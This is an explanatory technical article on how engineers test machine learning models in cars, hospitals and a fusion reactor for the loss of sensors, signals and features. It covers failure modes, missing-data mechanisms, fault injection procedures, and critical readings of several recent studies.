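# Testing machine learning models for the loss of sensors, signals and features in safety-critical systems

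## What happens when a learned model loses an input

A machine learning model in a car, a chemical plant or a hospital computes its output from measurements that arrive while it runs, such as camera images, pressure readings or laboratory results. These inputs can be lost when a cable works loose, mud covers a lens or a database goes offline for maintenance. Because a malfunction in a safety-critical system can injure or kill people, engineers need to find out beforehand how the model and the machinery around it will respond to a lost input. They do this by fault injection, in which they deliberately remove an input in recorded data, in a simulator or on the real machine, and observe the result.

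### A function with a value for every input

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit a set of examples. The weights usually stay unchanged after training, which makes the model a fixed function. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) writes this function as ŷ = f(X) for models that estimate a hard-to-measure quantity from sensors. The input X is a table with T rows, one per time step, and C columns, one per stream of sensor values. The output ŷ is a single estimate.

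A learned model computes an output for any table of numbers of the right size, including one in which a column is all zeros or repeats a single reading. Unless the designers built in a marker for "no measurement", the model has no way to represent a missing one, and it returns an estimate in the usual format and at the usual speed. Many classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, divide a total probability of one among the categories they were built with, even for a black image, and have no category for a camera that is off.

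Software can raise an error when data go missing, for instance because a table has the wrong size. But programmers often fill the gap with a number so that the program keeps running, which removes the only visible sign of the loss.

Faulty inputs can cause large errors. Brandt and colleagues show that a model estimating heart rate from a wristband makes substantial errors when one of its six inputs, the blood volume pulse, has a constant offset, even though the other five are correct. Across nine datasets and ten kinds of sensor failure, each of the six model types they tested did worse in at least one setting than a predictor that always returns the average of the training data. These are worst cases among hundreds of settings and don't indicate typical performance. But they show that a faulty sensor can mislead a model as well as deprive it of information, and the faulty values may still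 be within the physically valid range.

### Channels, sources and features

One example is a vehicle that brakes by itself for obstacles, using a camera, a radar and a lidar. The radar measures distance and relative speed with radio waves, and the lidar measures the distance to many points around the vehicle with laser light. A learned model combines their data into a score for "obstacle ahead", and a control program applies the brakes when the score is high enough.

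An input channel is one stream of values that reaches the model, such as the camera's pictures or the radar's distance reading. A source is the device or service that supplies one or more channels. The radar is one source with two channels, distance and relative speed, and if its power fails, the model loses both at the same time. In a hospital, the laboratory database is a source, and each blood test it delivers is a channel.

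A feature is a value that a program computes from raw channels before the model uses it. The vehicle might divide the distance to the car in front by the closing speed to get the time to collision; 30 metres at 10 metres per second gives three seconds. If the distance channel freezes at 30 metres while the gap keeps shrinking at that speed, the computed time to collision stays at three seconds, and the frozen reading can't be detected from that value alone. A feature can also be lost while every channel is healthy, if the program that computes it crashes.

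### Dropout and its neighbours

Dropout here means the loss of a channel, source or feature while the system runs. In machine learning, the word is better known as the name of a training method unrelated to sensors. That method switches off a random selection of a neural network's internal units at each training step, so that the network does not come to depend on any one of them, and leaves them all on when the network is in use. Dropout training, a third use of the word, hides sensor data during training to prepare a model for losing it in operation, though a model trained this way can still do badly when a real camera fails. *MambaFusion* (2026), a system that detects objects from camera and lidar data, blanked out a whole sensor at random during training, and Brandt and colleagues tested a similar method that masks single sensor channels.

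Noise is the easiest related fault to distinguish from a complete dropout. A camera at dusk produces grainy images in which every pixel is slightly wrong, but the pedestrian is still in the image, and a model can average out much of the grain over neighbouring pixels. After a complete dropout, the model has no pixels to average and must rely on its other channels or on earlier readings.

An unfamiliar scene is a different problem from a lost input. If a working camera takes a sharp picture of a lorry lying on its side across the road, the measurement is correct, but the training data lacked an example of this kind. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (Dong, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) names domain shift (conditions that differ from those in training) and sensor failure as separate causes of degradation in detectors that merge camera and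 lidar data. Its repair module stabilises the overall statistics of the merged data to counter domain shift, and suppresses the areas of the merged map that a degraded sensor has affected.

Sensor failure and distribution shift overlap. The training data may never have paired a black image with a normal lidar scan, so Brandt and colleagues describe sensor failures as one source of distribution shift. The more useful distinction is whether a simple check outside the model can detect the problem. A program that counts incoming frames can detect a dead camera but not a lorry lying on its side.

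An attacker might put a printed pattern on the lorry's rear doors, computed so that the detector misses the lorry. The attacker searches for the change that does the most damage, whereas a fault such as a loose connector is not chosen for its effect. But researchers usually limit the size of the change an attacker may make, and a dropout can erase a channel entirely, so resistance to one is little evidence of resistance to the other. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applied eight kinds of disturbance to camera images and three to radar data, in five designs that combine the two sensors. Moderate camera disturbances caused severe losses in performance; radar disturbances mattered less, particularly for detecting objects. These tests don't measure the effect of losing the camera signal entirely, but they are evidence against the assumption,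 also made about dropout, that a second sensor will make up for trouble in the first.

A blocked camera fits none of these categories neatly. When mud covers the lens, the camera and cable still work and frames arrive on time and at full size, so the program that counts frames detects no fault, but the images contain no information about the road. If the mud covers only a corner, the case is more like noise. If someone smeared it there deliberately, it is a crude attack. In fog or low sun, the lens is clean and the problem is in the scene.

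NHTSA, the United States road safety regulator, has been investigating Tesla's camera-based driving system, sold as Full Self-Driving, over crashes in glare and in airborne obscurants such as fog or dust. When it upgraded the investigation in March 2026, it wrote that in the crashes it had reviewed, the system did not detect the conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports nine incidents, one of which killed a pedestrian, and 3,203,754 vehicles under analysis. It also quotes the agency on further crashes in which the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, still refers to a "potential failure", so the investigation is open and has not yet found a defect.

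Nothing in these accounts suggests that a camera had stopped sending pictures. It is therefore reasonable to call an input a dropout when its channel no longer carries usable information about the scene. A fully blocked camera is then a dropout even though it still sends data, but a camera in light fog is not. Some cases in between can be classified either way, depending on what is convenient. Inputs can fail in several ways, including total loss, frozen values, gaps and drifts, and these failure modes call for different tests.

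### From a loose cable to the brakes

Suppose, to have something to calculate with, that the braking vehicle's score were a simple weighted sum:

score = 0.5c + 0.3r + 0.2l

Here c, r and l are the strength of the evidence for an obstacle in the camera, radar and lidar data, each between 0 and 1. The control program brakes when the score exceeds 0.6. The numbers are invented, and a real model has far more weights and combines its inputs in much more complicated ways, but the arithmetic shows the mechanism.

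Suppose a corroded connector behind a car's windscreen holds for months, then fails one evening when the car hits a pothole at 50 kilometres per hour. Camera frames stop reaching the computer. The program that passes camera data to the model was written so that a missing frame never halts the computer, so it sends a black image instead. A pedestrian then steps into the road. With all sensors working, the evidence would have been c = 0.9, r = 0.5 and l = 0.9, giving a score of 0.78, and the car would have braked. With the black image, c is 0 and the score is 0.33, so the car does not brake and continues at about 14 metres per second.

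A score of 0.33 is unremarkable, since a bush at the kerb might produce it when every sensor is working. Radar and lidar had also supplied enough evidence to brake. If the program had detected the loss of the camera and divided the remaining sum by the remaining weight, 0.5, it would have arrived at 0.66 and braked. Replacing the black image with the last good frame would not have helped, because that frame showed an empty road, and it would have made the fault harder to notice for anyone checking the images.

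Safety engineers have standard terms for these steps. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error". The corroded connector is the fault, which was dormant for months and became active at the pothole. The black image in the computer's memory and the model's resulting low score are both errors. The failure occurs when the vehicle does not brake for a pedestrian ahead.

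These labels depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. The camera and its cable also form a system, which had already failed at the pothole. For the braking system, that failure is a fault. Failure counts in a test report therefore have to include which system failed.

Avižienis and colleagues point out that many errors never affect a system's external behaviour. On an empty road, the black image has no observable effect because the correct output is "no obstacle" anyway. The vehicle might drive for an hour like this. A test that averages performance over long stretches of empty road could therefore make the loss of a camera look harmless.

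A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm, here a vehicle driving towards a pedestrian it has not detected. Losing the camera does not create this hazard unless there is also a pedestrian in the vehicle's path. Safety is therefore a different property from reliability. Reliability is the continuity of correct service, while Avižienis and colleagues define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. A car that pulls over whenever a sensor fails is unreliable but may be quite safe. If it instead continues at walking pace using radar and lidar, it is in what they call a degraded mode, in which it still offers part of its service.

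Redundancy means having more than one way to obtain what the system needs. The vehicle's three sensors provide it only if the model can do the job with two, and training with all three present does little to teach the model to do so. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) describes the usual result: detectors that merge camera and lidar data into a common bird's-eye view work well in ideal conditions but deteriorate substantially when one sensor's data are missing, corrupted or noisy. A detector can also depend more on one sensor than the other. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) blocked each sensor in turn in one well-known detector of this type. Detection held up when the camera was blocked but dropped significantly when the lidar was blocked. The comparison rests partly on inspection of example scenes, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect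 than for its size. It also covers only one pairing of sensors. In the camera and radar systems that *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* examined, problems with the camera did more damage, so an engineer cannot tell which loss will matter most just from knowing which sensors a system has.

Redundant sensors can also fail together. Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The official account is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French civil aviation safety investigators. The aircraft had three Pitot probes, tubes that sense air pressure to measure airspeed, and each fed its own chain of computation. The flight control computers normally used the median of the three speeds and rejected any value that strayed too far from the other two.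 Ice crystals likely obstructed the probes, the speeds disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected. The left display was wrong for 29 seconds, the standby instrument for 54 and the right display for at most 61. The pilots received no clear message that the speeds were inconsistent. Within a minute their control inputs had taken the aircraft outside its safe range of flight, and it hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. No learned model was involved; the computers compared the speeds using fixed rules written by engineers.

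Before a company puts the braking vehicle on the road, it may have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The company might claim, for example, that in city traffic at up to 50 kilometres per hour, the loss of any single sensor leads to a collision no more often than some agreed limit. Tests that remove the camera input supply part of the evidence, and their value depends on the answers to three questions. How can engineers simulate a loss so that the model receives what it would receive from a broken cable or a failed database? How much degradation, meaning the drop in performance compared with having all inputs intact, is tolerable before the vehicle has to slow down or stop? What does a passed test prove about losses that nobody tested?

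## How inputs fail, singly and together

Before simulating losses, engineers list the failures they want to imitate. This list is the fault model, and it describes each failure by its mode, timing and dependence. The mode is how the values go wrong, such as a black image or a frozen number. The timing is when the failure starts and how long it lasts. The dependence is how the failure is connected to other failures and to outside conditions such as frost. For example, an engineer can reproduce "camera frames stop at a hard jolt and do not return for the rest of the journey, while radar and lidar keep working", but "the camera fails" is too vague to test.

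### Failure modes

Balaban, Saxena and colleagues (2009), in *Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications*, sorted sensor faults into five categories by their effect on the signal. Four of them have simple formulas. If X is the true signal and Y is the sensor's output, then, leaving out background noise:

- bias: Y = X + b, where b is a constant error
- drift: Y = X + b(t), where the error changes over time
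- scaling: Y = a(t) · X, where a(t) is a factor that stretches or shrinks the signal
- hard fault: Y = C, where C is a constant

In the remaining category, noise, a random series replaces the signal. A hard fault with C = 0 is a loss of signal, and one with any other constant value is a stuck sensor. Faults of any category can come and go, and Balaban and colleagues consider these intermittent faults the hardest to track.

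The same damage can cause different failure modes. A thermocouple measures temperature at the junction of two metals, and a corroded junction can cause a bias, a scaling error, an intermittent signal or no signal. If the thermocouple starts to detach from the surface it measures, the junction is cooler than the surface and the reading is too low. Knowing which part broke is therefore not enough to choose which fault to inject in a test.

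Brandt and colleagues compare these categories, which come from aerospace, with a list that Jesus and colleagues drew up for wireless sensor networks: offset, drift, crash, trimming, outliers and noise. The lists largely agree, but the second usefully adds trimming, or saturation. A trimmed sensor is accurate within its range, but beyond it the reading stops at the limit or follows the true value only weakly. The ten modes in Brandt and colleagues' own benchmark are more specific versions of the same few types.

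Both lists mainly describe the values that one sensor produces. Sending those values to the model can add delays, gaps and late starts. The table shows what a model would receive from a temperature sensor that takes one reading per second while the true temperature rises from 70 to 80 degrees. A dash means no value arrives.

| Mode | Values received |
|---|---|
| No fault | 70, 72, 74, 76, 78, 80 |
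| Total loss after two readings | 70, 72, –, –, –, – |
| Stuck value | 70, 72, 72, 72, 72, 72 |
| Delay of two seconds | –, –, 70, 72, 74, 76 |
| Gap | 70, 72, –, –, 78, 80 |
| Late start | –, –, 74, 76, 78, 80 |
| Saturation at 75 degrees | 70, 72, 74, 75, 75, 75 |
| Bias of 5 degrees | 75, 77, 79, 81, 83, 85 |
| Drift of 1 degree per second | 70, 73, 76, 79, 82, 85 |

A program that counts readings can detect the dashes, but the stuck, saturated, biased and drifting channels each deliver a full row of believable numbers. The biased and drifting channels both end at 85 degrees, but they would have different effects on a model that used the rate of change, because the biased channel still shows the correct two degrees per second while the drifting one shows three. Saturation does no harm until the temperature passes 75 degrees, which may be when an operator needs the reading.

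Delayed data are correct values that arrive too late. If a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour receives camera images 0.2 seconds late, a stationary obstacle ahead is about 2.8 metres nearer than it appears. Stale data can be much older. If a hospital's laboratory database goes offline, the program that passes on results might keep supplying a patient's potassium level from six in the morning. The value was correct when measured, but the number alone doesn't show how old it is.

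Data feeds often fail without any broken hardware. If a laboratory changes its unit for blood glucose from millimoles per litre to milligrams per decilitre, every value becomes 18 times as large, which is a scaling fault. A renamed database column can cause the total loss of an input. Network receivers usually discard damaged messages, so corruption in transit leaves a gap in the data.

A fault in a raw channel may or may not reach the features computed from it. Adams, DeCollo and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Sensor Faults on Condition Monitoring of a Hydraulic Actuator*, worked this out for two common features, the mean and the variance of a signal over a period. Suppose a fault adds a constant offset b and random noise with variance τ² to a signal with mean μ and variance σ². The features become:

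mean = μ + b

variance = σ² + τ²

An offset therefore leaves the variance unchanged, and noise leaves the mean unchanged on average. In tests by Adams and colleagues with 17 sensors on a hydraulic machine, offsets had no effect on models that used only variances and quickly degraded those that used only means. Noise began to hurt the mean-based models only when it affected more than ten sensors. The faults were in the training data and the test data were clean, so the accuracy figures don't measure the effect of a sensor failing in operation. The formulas apply in both cases, and they also suggest that once a frozen value fills the whole period, the variance is zero while the mean still looks normal. A model could then treat the data as coming from a machine running very smoothly.

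Test engineers also need realistic fault sizes. Balaban and colleagues collected published values and found drifts that ended 6% to 75% away from the normal value, with a median of 29%. Intermittent dropouts came in groups of 2 to 10. But they found very few published records of real sensor faults, and the values come from sensors as different as fuel-flow meters and gyroscopes. The values are therefore starting points for a test, but poor estimates for any particular sensor.

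### Losses that depend on the situation

Statisticians have studied missing data since long before engineers tested learned models for dropout. *On the Inherent Privacy Amplification of Missing Data* (2026) credits Donald Rubin's work of 1976 with the idea that one has to model how data go missing. The model describes a mask, a row of ones and zeros that marks which values are present, and the probability of each mask. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (2025) gives the usual definitions of three mechanisms:

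- Data are missing completely at random if the probability of a loss depends on neither the observed nor the unobserved data. A connector that fails from age, at any hour and in any weather, comes close.
- Data are missing at random if the probability depends only on observed data. A camera that cuts out in hot weather is an example, provided that a working thermometer records the heat.
- Data are missing not at random if the probability depends on unobserved data, such as the missing value itself or the outcome that the model is trying to predict. A pressure gauge that breaks during a pressure surge is an example.

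The name "missing at random" is misleading, since such losses can follow a strict rule. They are easier to deal with because the data needed to describe the rule are available.

*Communication-constrained multiagent risk estimation* (2026) simulated all three mechanisms in artificial patients with sore throats. In one version, each field that could go missing did so with probability 0.30. In another, the probability depended on three fields that were always present. In the last, it depended on the field's own value:

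p = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + 1.8x))

Here x is 1 if the patient has the symptom and 0 if not, and α was chosen so that on average 30% of the values went missing. If half the patients had a symptom, the simulation would delete its value for about 47% of those who had it and 13% of those who did not. The overall rate is still 30%, so a tester can't tell from the percentage of missing data alone which kind of loss the model faced.

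In hospitals, for example, a model lacks an input whenever doctors decide not to order a test. Sim, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Informative Presence*, studied a model that warns of death, cardiac arrest or an unplanned transfer to intensive care within six hours. They used records of 6,039 hospital stays in Daegu, South Korea, 217 of which involved such an event. Blood lactate, which can rise when the body is short of oxygen, was missing for 7.37% of patients with an event and over 80% of the others.

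From these figures, at most about 0.3% of the patients without a lactate result had an event, compared with at least 14% of those with one. This difference exists before anyone looks at the result. The likely reason is that doctors order the test when they are worried, though the mix of patients may account for part of it. About 64% of the stays were in obstetrics and gynaecology, where emergencies and lactate tests are probably both less common. The general pattern also appears elsewhere. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) reports that, among 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care, those in a class for severe illness had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as those in the healthiest class.

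Sim and colleagues built two experimental models to find out whether the ordering pattern alone helps prediction. One used five vital signs and the patient's age. The other also received a yes-or-no entry for whether doctors had ordered laboratory tests, but not the results. They compared the models by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with an event than to one without. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The extra entry raised the AUROC modestly, from 0.831 to 0.849.

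Filling in the unordered tests with random values near the average of the existing results lowered the original model's AUROC from 0.918 to 0.883. The model normally replaces a missing result with the patient's previous one or, if there is none, with a normal value. The average risk score of patients without an event also rose, from 7.7 to 10.6 on a scale of 0 to 100. Existing results come disproportionately from patients who worried their doctors, so the filled-in values probably made healthy patients look sicker. Several of the researchers work for AITRICS, which makes the model, so an independent replication would be welcome, but the reasoning doesn't depend on this product.

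Random masking does not reproduce the ways inputs go missing in practice. Suppose a tester deletes 30% of the lactate results at random. The deletions can only affect patients who had a result, and they affect the very sick and the less sick among them at the same rate. When nobody orders the test, however, the blanks are mostly among healthy patients, and when a database fails, every result disappears at once. *Representation Learning of Lab Values via Masked AutoEncoders* (2025) shows how this limitation arises. It hid existing laboratory values in the test data, one type of test at a time, and scored a model's reconstructions of them. Such an evaluation can't include a test that nobody ordered, because there is no true value to compare with the reconstruction.

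Sim and colleagues came closer to simulating an outage when they withheld everything except vital signs and age from the original model. Its AUROC fell only from 0.918 to 0.896, but this is an average over all patients. In a real outage, the model would use a normal lactate value for any patient without an earlier result, including one whose level is dangerously high. The model receives the same blank whether a test was not ordered or its result was not delivered, but only the absence of an order should be taken as mildly reassuring.

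The mechanism behind missing values can also change after the developers have finished the model, and *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* includes such changes in its simulations. If a hospital starts to measure lactate in every patient on admission, a missing value no longer suggests good health, even though no equipment has failed. In machines, too, the loss of a sensor can depend on operating conditions. Ice likely blocked the Pitot probes of Air France flight 447 in flight conditions where the crew badly needed to know their speed.

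### Missing data in a fusion experiment

One recent study measured how inputs go missing in a real tokamak and then tested machine learning models on a range of simulated losses. A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from its atoms. In a disruption, the plasma escapes within milliseconds and releases its energy into the walls, which can permanently damage a large reactor. A warning of 50 to 100 milliseconds would give the control system time to shut the plasma down safely.

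*Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (Gupta, 2026) uses recordings from MAST, a British tokamak that ran from 1999 to 2013. Its task comes from TokaMark, a public set of prediction problems based on MAST recordings. The model receives 150 milliseconds of data from 18 signals and predicts what the electric current in the plasma will be 100 milliseconds later. A sudden fall in this current is one of the clearest signs of a disruption.

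Gupta counted missing values in 300 shots, the individual runs of a tokamak. Plasma current and coil currents were never missing. An interferometer that measures density lacked 15.0% of its data on average, and a spectrometer that measures light from the plasma lacked 14.4%. For both, the missing data usually formed one block at the start of the shot. The same trigger signal starts both instruments, so if it is late, both are absent together. Gupta reports that their percentages of missing data were identical in every shot. This can't be quite right, because the averages differ and the interferometer was missing entirely from 23 shots but the spectrometer from only 7. The match probably holds for shots in which both instruments recorded something. A tester who removed the two channels independently would rarely reproduce the loss that a late trigger causes.

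The study then tested six kinds of failure:

- zeros in place of 10%, 25% or 50% of all values, chosen at random
- the loss of one, three or six randomly chosen channels
- the loss of each category of instrument in turn
- a gap across all channels covering 20%, 40% or 60% of the time window, at the start, at a random position or at the end
- the joint loss of related instruments, such as the two that share a trigger
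- the loss of the last 10%, 25% or 50% of the window, meant to imitate sensors failing just before a disruption

Gupta compared four models, each trained once on 200 shots and tested on 50 others. XGBoost combines many decision trees and uses 142 summary statistics, such as each signal's average, last value and slope. The other three use the signals as time series. An LSTM processes them step by step and keeps a running memory, a transformer weighs all time steps against one another, and a convolutional network, or CNN, slides small filters along each channel. The error is scaled so that always predicting the average current would score 1.0. The percentages are the increases in error when zeros replaced the lost values.

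| Model | Error with all inputs | Half of values lost at random | Gap at start of window | Gap at end of window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.494 | +145% | about 0% | +8% to +37% |
| LSTM | 0.496 | +57% | 0% | +212% |
| Transformer | 0.470 | +85% | up to +53% | +143% to +205% |
| CNN | 0.528 | +201% | up to +29% | +68% to +168% |

For the LSTM, the timing of missing data mattered far more than the amount. Losing the first 60% of the window did not increase its error, but losing the last 10% raised it by 212%. XGBoost's error rose by at most 37%, but the two results are not directly comparable. For XGBoost, Gupta altered only the summary statistics most sensitive to a gap (the first value, the last value and the slope) and did not remove the end of the window from the data. Removing it could raise XGBoost's error by more.

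Filling a gap covering 10% of the window with zeros raised the LSTM's error by 212%, but filling it with the last valid reading raised the error by only 1.7%. The zeros themselves must have caused nearly all the damage. At least for short gaps, this casts doubt on Gupta's conclusion that the last few time steps are irreplaceable for the LSTM. Repeating the last reading helped less in longer gaps, presumably because the missing data contained changes that earlier readings could not reveal. In the longest gap, replacing lost values with the training average raised the error from 1.55 to 1.88.

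The failure that Gupta had found in the real data, the loss of two instruments with a shared trigger, did little harm, raising the error by less than 20% in all four models. Gupta suggests that the models had learned to manage without these signals because they were often missing in training, though the signals may carry little information about the plasma current. Removing the plasma current itself raised the error most in three of the four models, by 140% in the LSTM, which is unsurprising because the models predict that same quantity. But Gupta notes that when the main current sensor failed at another tokamak, Alcator C-Mod, its operators reconstructed the current from magnetic pickup coils and saw no drop in disruption detection. The four models had similar coil data but did not learn to make the same substitution.

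Gupta also combined the results into a robustness score by dividing the error with all inputs by the error in each zero-filled scenario, then averaging the ratios. A score of 1 means zero-filling had no effect. The LSTM scored 0.808, better than the transformer at 0.765 and the CNN at 0.764, even though its performance collapsed when the end of the window was missing. Such a score depends on how many harmless scenarios the tester includes.

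The study then raised an alarm when the predicted current fell below a chosen fraction of its average for that shot. The table gives the share of the 50 test shots in which the alarm came before the disruption, first with all inputs and then with the last 25% of the window missing.

| Model | All inputs | Zeros | Training average | Last valid reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.52 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
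| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| CNN | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.78 |

The LSTM missed every disruption when zeros replaced the missing values but caught all 50 when the training average did, although the average had increased its prediction error in the longest gap. Gupta considers this reversal the most practically significant finding and recommends testing substitute values separately for prediction and for alarms. The recommendation is sensible, but the detection rate of 1.00 is weak evidence that the alarm works. All 50 test shots ended in a disruption, so the study could not measure false alarms, and an alarm that sounded in every shot regardless of the data would also score 1.00. The LSTM did much better with part of its data missing than with complete data, which is suspicious. The average values may have pushed the predicted current below the alarm threshold every time.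 Random dropout also left detection rates unchanged or raised them, and Gupta attributes the increase to noise that happened to trigger alarms.

The study as a whole has other limits. Gupta, an independent researcher working alone, trained each model only once, so it is unknown how much the results would vary between training runs. The alarm thresholds were chosen to work best on the test shots themselves, which inflates the results. Even with all inputs, the average warning time was only 12 to 15 milliseconds.

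The most serious gap is that the fault model behind the LSTM's worst predictions, a loss of data just before a disruption, was not based on the missing data Gupta measured. Those data were missing at the start of shots, where the LSTM did not need them. Gupta argues that heat and electromagnetic bursts damage sensors as a disruption approaches, which is physically plausible, but also reports expert feedback that on other tokamaks instruments more often fail after the disruption has begun. The study shows that an LSTM can break down if its latest readings turn to zero, but how often this happens in a real tokamak is still unknown.

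### Building a fault list

Engineers usually start with a failure mode and effects analysis, a systematic review of how each part can fail and what would follow. For the braking vehicle's camera, a team would review the lens, image sensor, connector, power supply and image-processing software. For each part, they would list the possible failures, what the model would then receive and what the vehicle might do. Teams often also rate how severe, likely and easy to notice each failure is.

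The team can miss shared causes if it goes through the parts one at a time, so it also needs to record what the parts have in common, such as a fuse, a clock, a network switch or a trigger. If one fuse supplies both the camera and the radar, the list should include an entry for losing both together, because this can be far more likely than two independent failures. Balaban and colleagues limited their study to faults inside sensors, but noted that many other faults start in power supplies and in the electronics that digitise the signals.

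Maintenance records show which of these failures have happened and roughly how often, but they show less about how the failures affected the data. An entry such as "replaced camera connector" could describe a clean break or three weeks of flickering images, and the mechanic may have replaced a part that was working.

Logs of the incoming data can fill in some of this detail. Arrival times show when gaps began and how long they lasted, and long runs of identical values may reveal a frozen channel. Comparing channels shows which disappear together, as Gupta's count did for the two instruments with a shared trigger. Engineers can also check whether losses are more common in cold weather, at high speed or shortly before an emergency stop. *Testing MCAR via covariances* (2025) describes Little's test as the most widely used statistical check for completely random losses. The test compares estimates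 from records with different patterns of missing values. If the estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the losses are not completely random. The recorded data alone generally can't settle whether losses depend on the missing values themselves, though a second sensor or a bench test can sometimes supply those values.

Logs also miss some of the worst faults. A slow drift may trigger no error message, and a power failure that stops the sensors may stop the recorder too. For these faults, the team has to rely on analysis of the parts and on cautious assumptions. For example, if no workshop has reported a failure of the fuse shared by the camera and the radar, the team has no record of how long such a failure lasts, so it can assume in the test that both sensors stay off for the rest of the journey.

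## How a loss is simulated and what the model receives instead

To turn each entry on the fault list into a test, engineers decide where in the system to create the fault, when it starts and ends, and what the model receives during the fault. The last decision is easy to overlook, but the model requires a number for every channel, so a tester who removes a reading has to put another value in its place. This substitute can do more damage than the loss of information, as the zeros did in Gupta's fusion experiment.

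### An injection, step by step

*Fault Injection Testing MIL*, a guide from the car industry standards association ASAM, gives a generic procedure. The tester brings the system into a chosen state with normal inputs, injects the fault, continues the run and records the response. The test specification also includes the expected response.

The guide's example tests an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front. The test is closed-loop, so the controller's output moves a simulated car and changes the later inputs. The car in front accelerates to 40 kilometres per hour in eight seconds and holds its speed, with the test car 40 metres behind. Two seconds later, the test program overrides the distance reading, and the simulation continues for another five seconds. A failed sensor could plausibly produce either a zero or a NaN ("not a number", a code for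 an undefined result), so the tester runs the simulation once with each. The failure must not make the car brake hard, so a script searches the recorded acceleration for values below the legal limit.

Zero and NaN can cause opposite errors. A distance of zero means that the cars are touching, so a simple controller would brake as hard as it could. Ordinary comparisons with NaN are false, so a rule such as "brake if the distance is under 10 metres" would never apply. If the NaN carried through to the acceleration output, a script that only looked for values below the limit would pass a broken controller, so the script also needs to check that the output is a number. Because the car in front never slows down, this scenario can't be used to test whether the test car would still brake when it should.

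Testers working with recorded data set when a loss starts and how long it lasts by frame number. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit with 94 routines for corrupting camera, lidar and radar recordings. The toolkit schedules faults in bursts, which are unbroken runs of faulty frames, and leaves a chosen number of clean frames at the start and end of the recording. A model with a memory needs the clean frames at the start so that the test simulates losing an input on the road rather than starting up with the fault already present. The toolkit derives all random choices from one starting number, called a seed, and logs the fault in every frame, so another team can recreate the same faulty data.

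The tester then runs the system twice, with and without the fault. Suppose the braking vehicle's recording has ten frames per second and a pedestrian steps into the road at frame 300. In the clean run, the model's score crosses the braking threshold at frame 305. With black images from frame 290 onwards, it crosses at frame 312. The fault delays the braking decision by 0.7 seconds, during which a vehicle at 50 kilometres per hour travels almost 10 metres. Traffic or lighting can't explain the difference because both runs used the same recording. This is an open-loop test, in which the model's output does not change what happens next.

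In a closed-loop test, the faulty and fault-free runs can share only the scenario and the starting conditions, because they diverge as soon as the car behaves differently. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes a tool that first runs fault-free "golden" simulations for comparison. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, also compared faulty runs with fault-free ones, using Baidu Apollo, a driving system in commercial use. They looked for four kinds of safety violation: a collision, an obstruction of other traffic, a speeding or red-light offence, and a failure to reach the destination. They counted a violation only if the fault-free run of the same scenario had none.

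This rule keeps mistakes Apollo makes without a fault out of the count, but it also discards scenarios in which a fault makes an already bad outcome worse. Some simulators also vary slightly from run to run, and running the scenario twice without a fault shows how large that variation can be.

### Where to inject the fault

Data pass through several stages between the sensor and the model's output, and a tester can simulate a loss at any of them. The test does not cover the stages before that point.

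| Injection point | Example | Realism | Cost | What the test skips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Cover the lens or pull the plug | Highest | High: needs a vehicle, a test site and staff | Damage too slow or too destructive to stage |
| Sensor driver, the software that reads the device | Stop or delay its messages | High for software and timing | Moderate: needs the real computer and software | Optics, connectors and wiring |
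| Raw data | Blacken recorded images | Depends on the imitation | Low: thousands of runs | Also the driver and its timing |
| Computed feature | Overwrite the time to collision | Lower | Low | Also the program that computes the feature |
| Internal representation | Set the camera's part of the network to zero | Lowest | Very low | Also the layers that process the image |

Physical tests can check the results of simulations. Tian and colleagues used a real car running Apollo to try to reproduce violations they had found in simulation. They covered parts of the camera lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, tilted or moved the lidar, and shone a strong torch at both sensors. Cardboard boxes represented other road users. In five rounds of ten cases per fault, an average of 60% of the violations recurred with the paper, 62% with the confetti, 80% to 82% with the misplaced lidar and 92% with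 the torch.

Tian and colleagues conclude that the effects are "reliable and deterministic" in the real world. This is hard to reconcile with the camera results, in which about four in ten violations did not recur. The experiment tested only cases that had gone wrong in simulation, so it measures how often the simulation raised a false alarm but not how often it missed a real danger.

Possenti and colleagues inject faults into raw data, meaning finished camera images, lidar point clouds and radar scans. These formats are common in public datasets, so other teams can use the toolkit without a manufacturer's private software. But working on finished data means that the toolkit imitates the symptoms of faults and does not simulate the physics behind them. Possenti and colleagues also have not calibrated the four severity levels against measurements of damaged sensors, so a "severe" fault in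 the toolkit may be milder or harsher than a severe fault in a real sensor.

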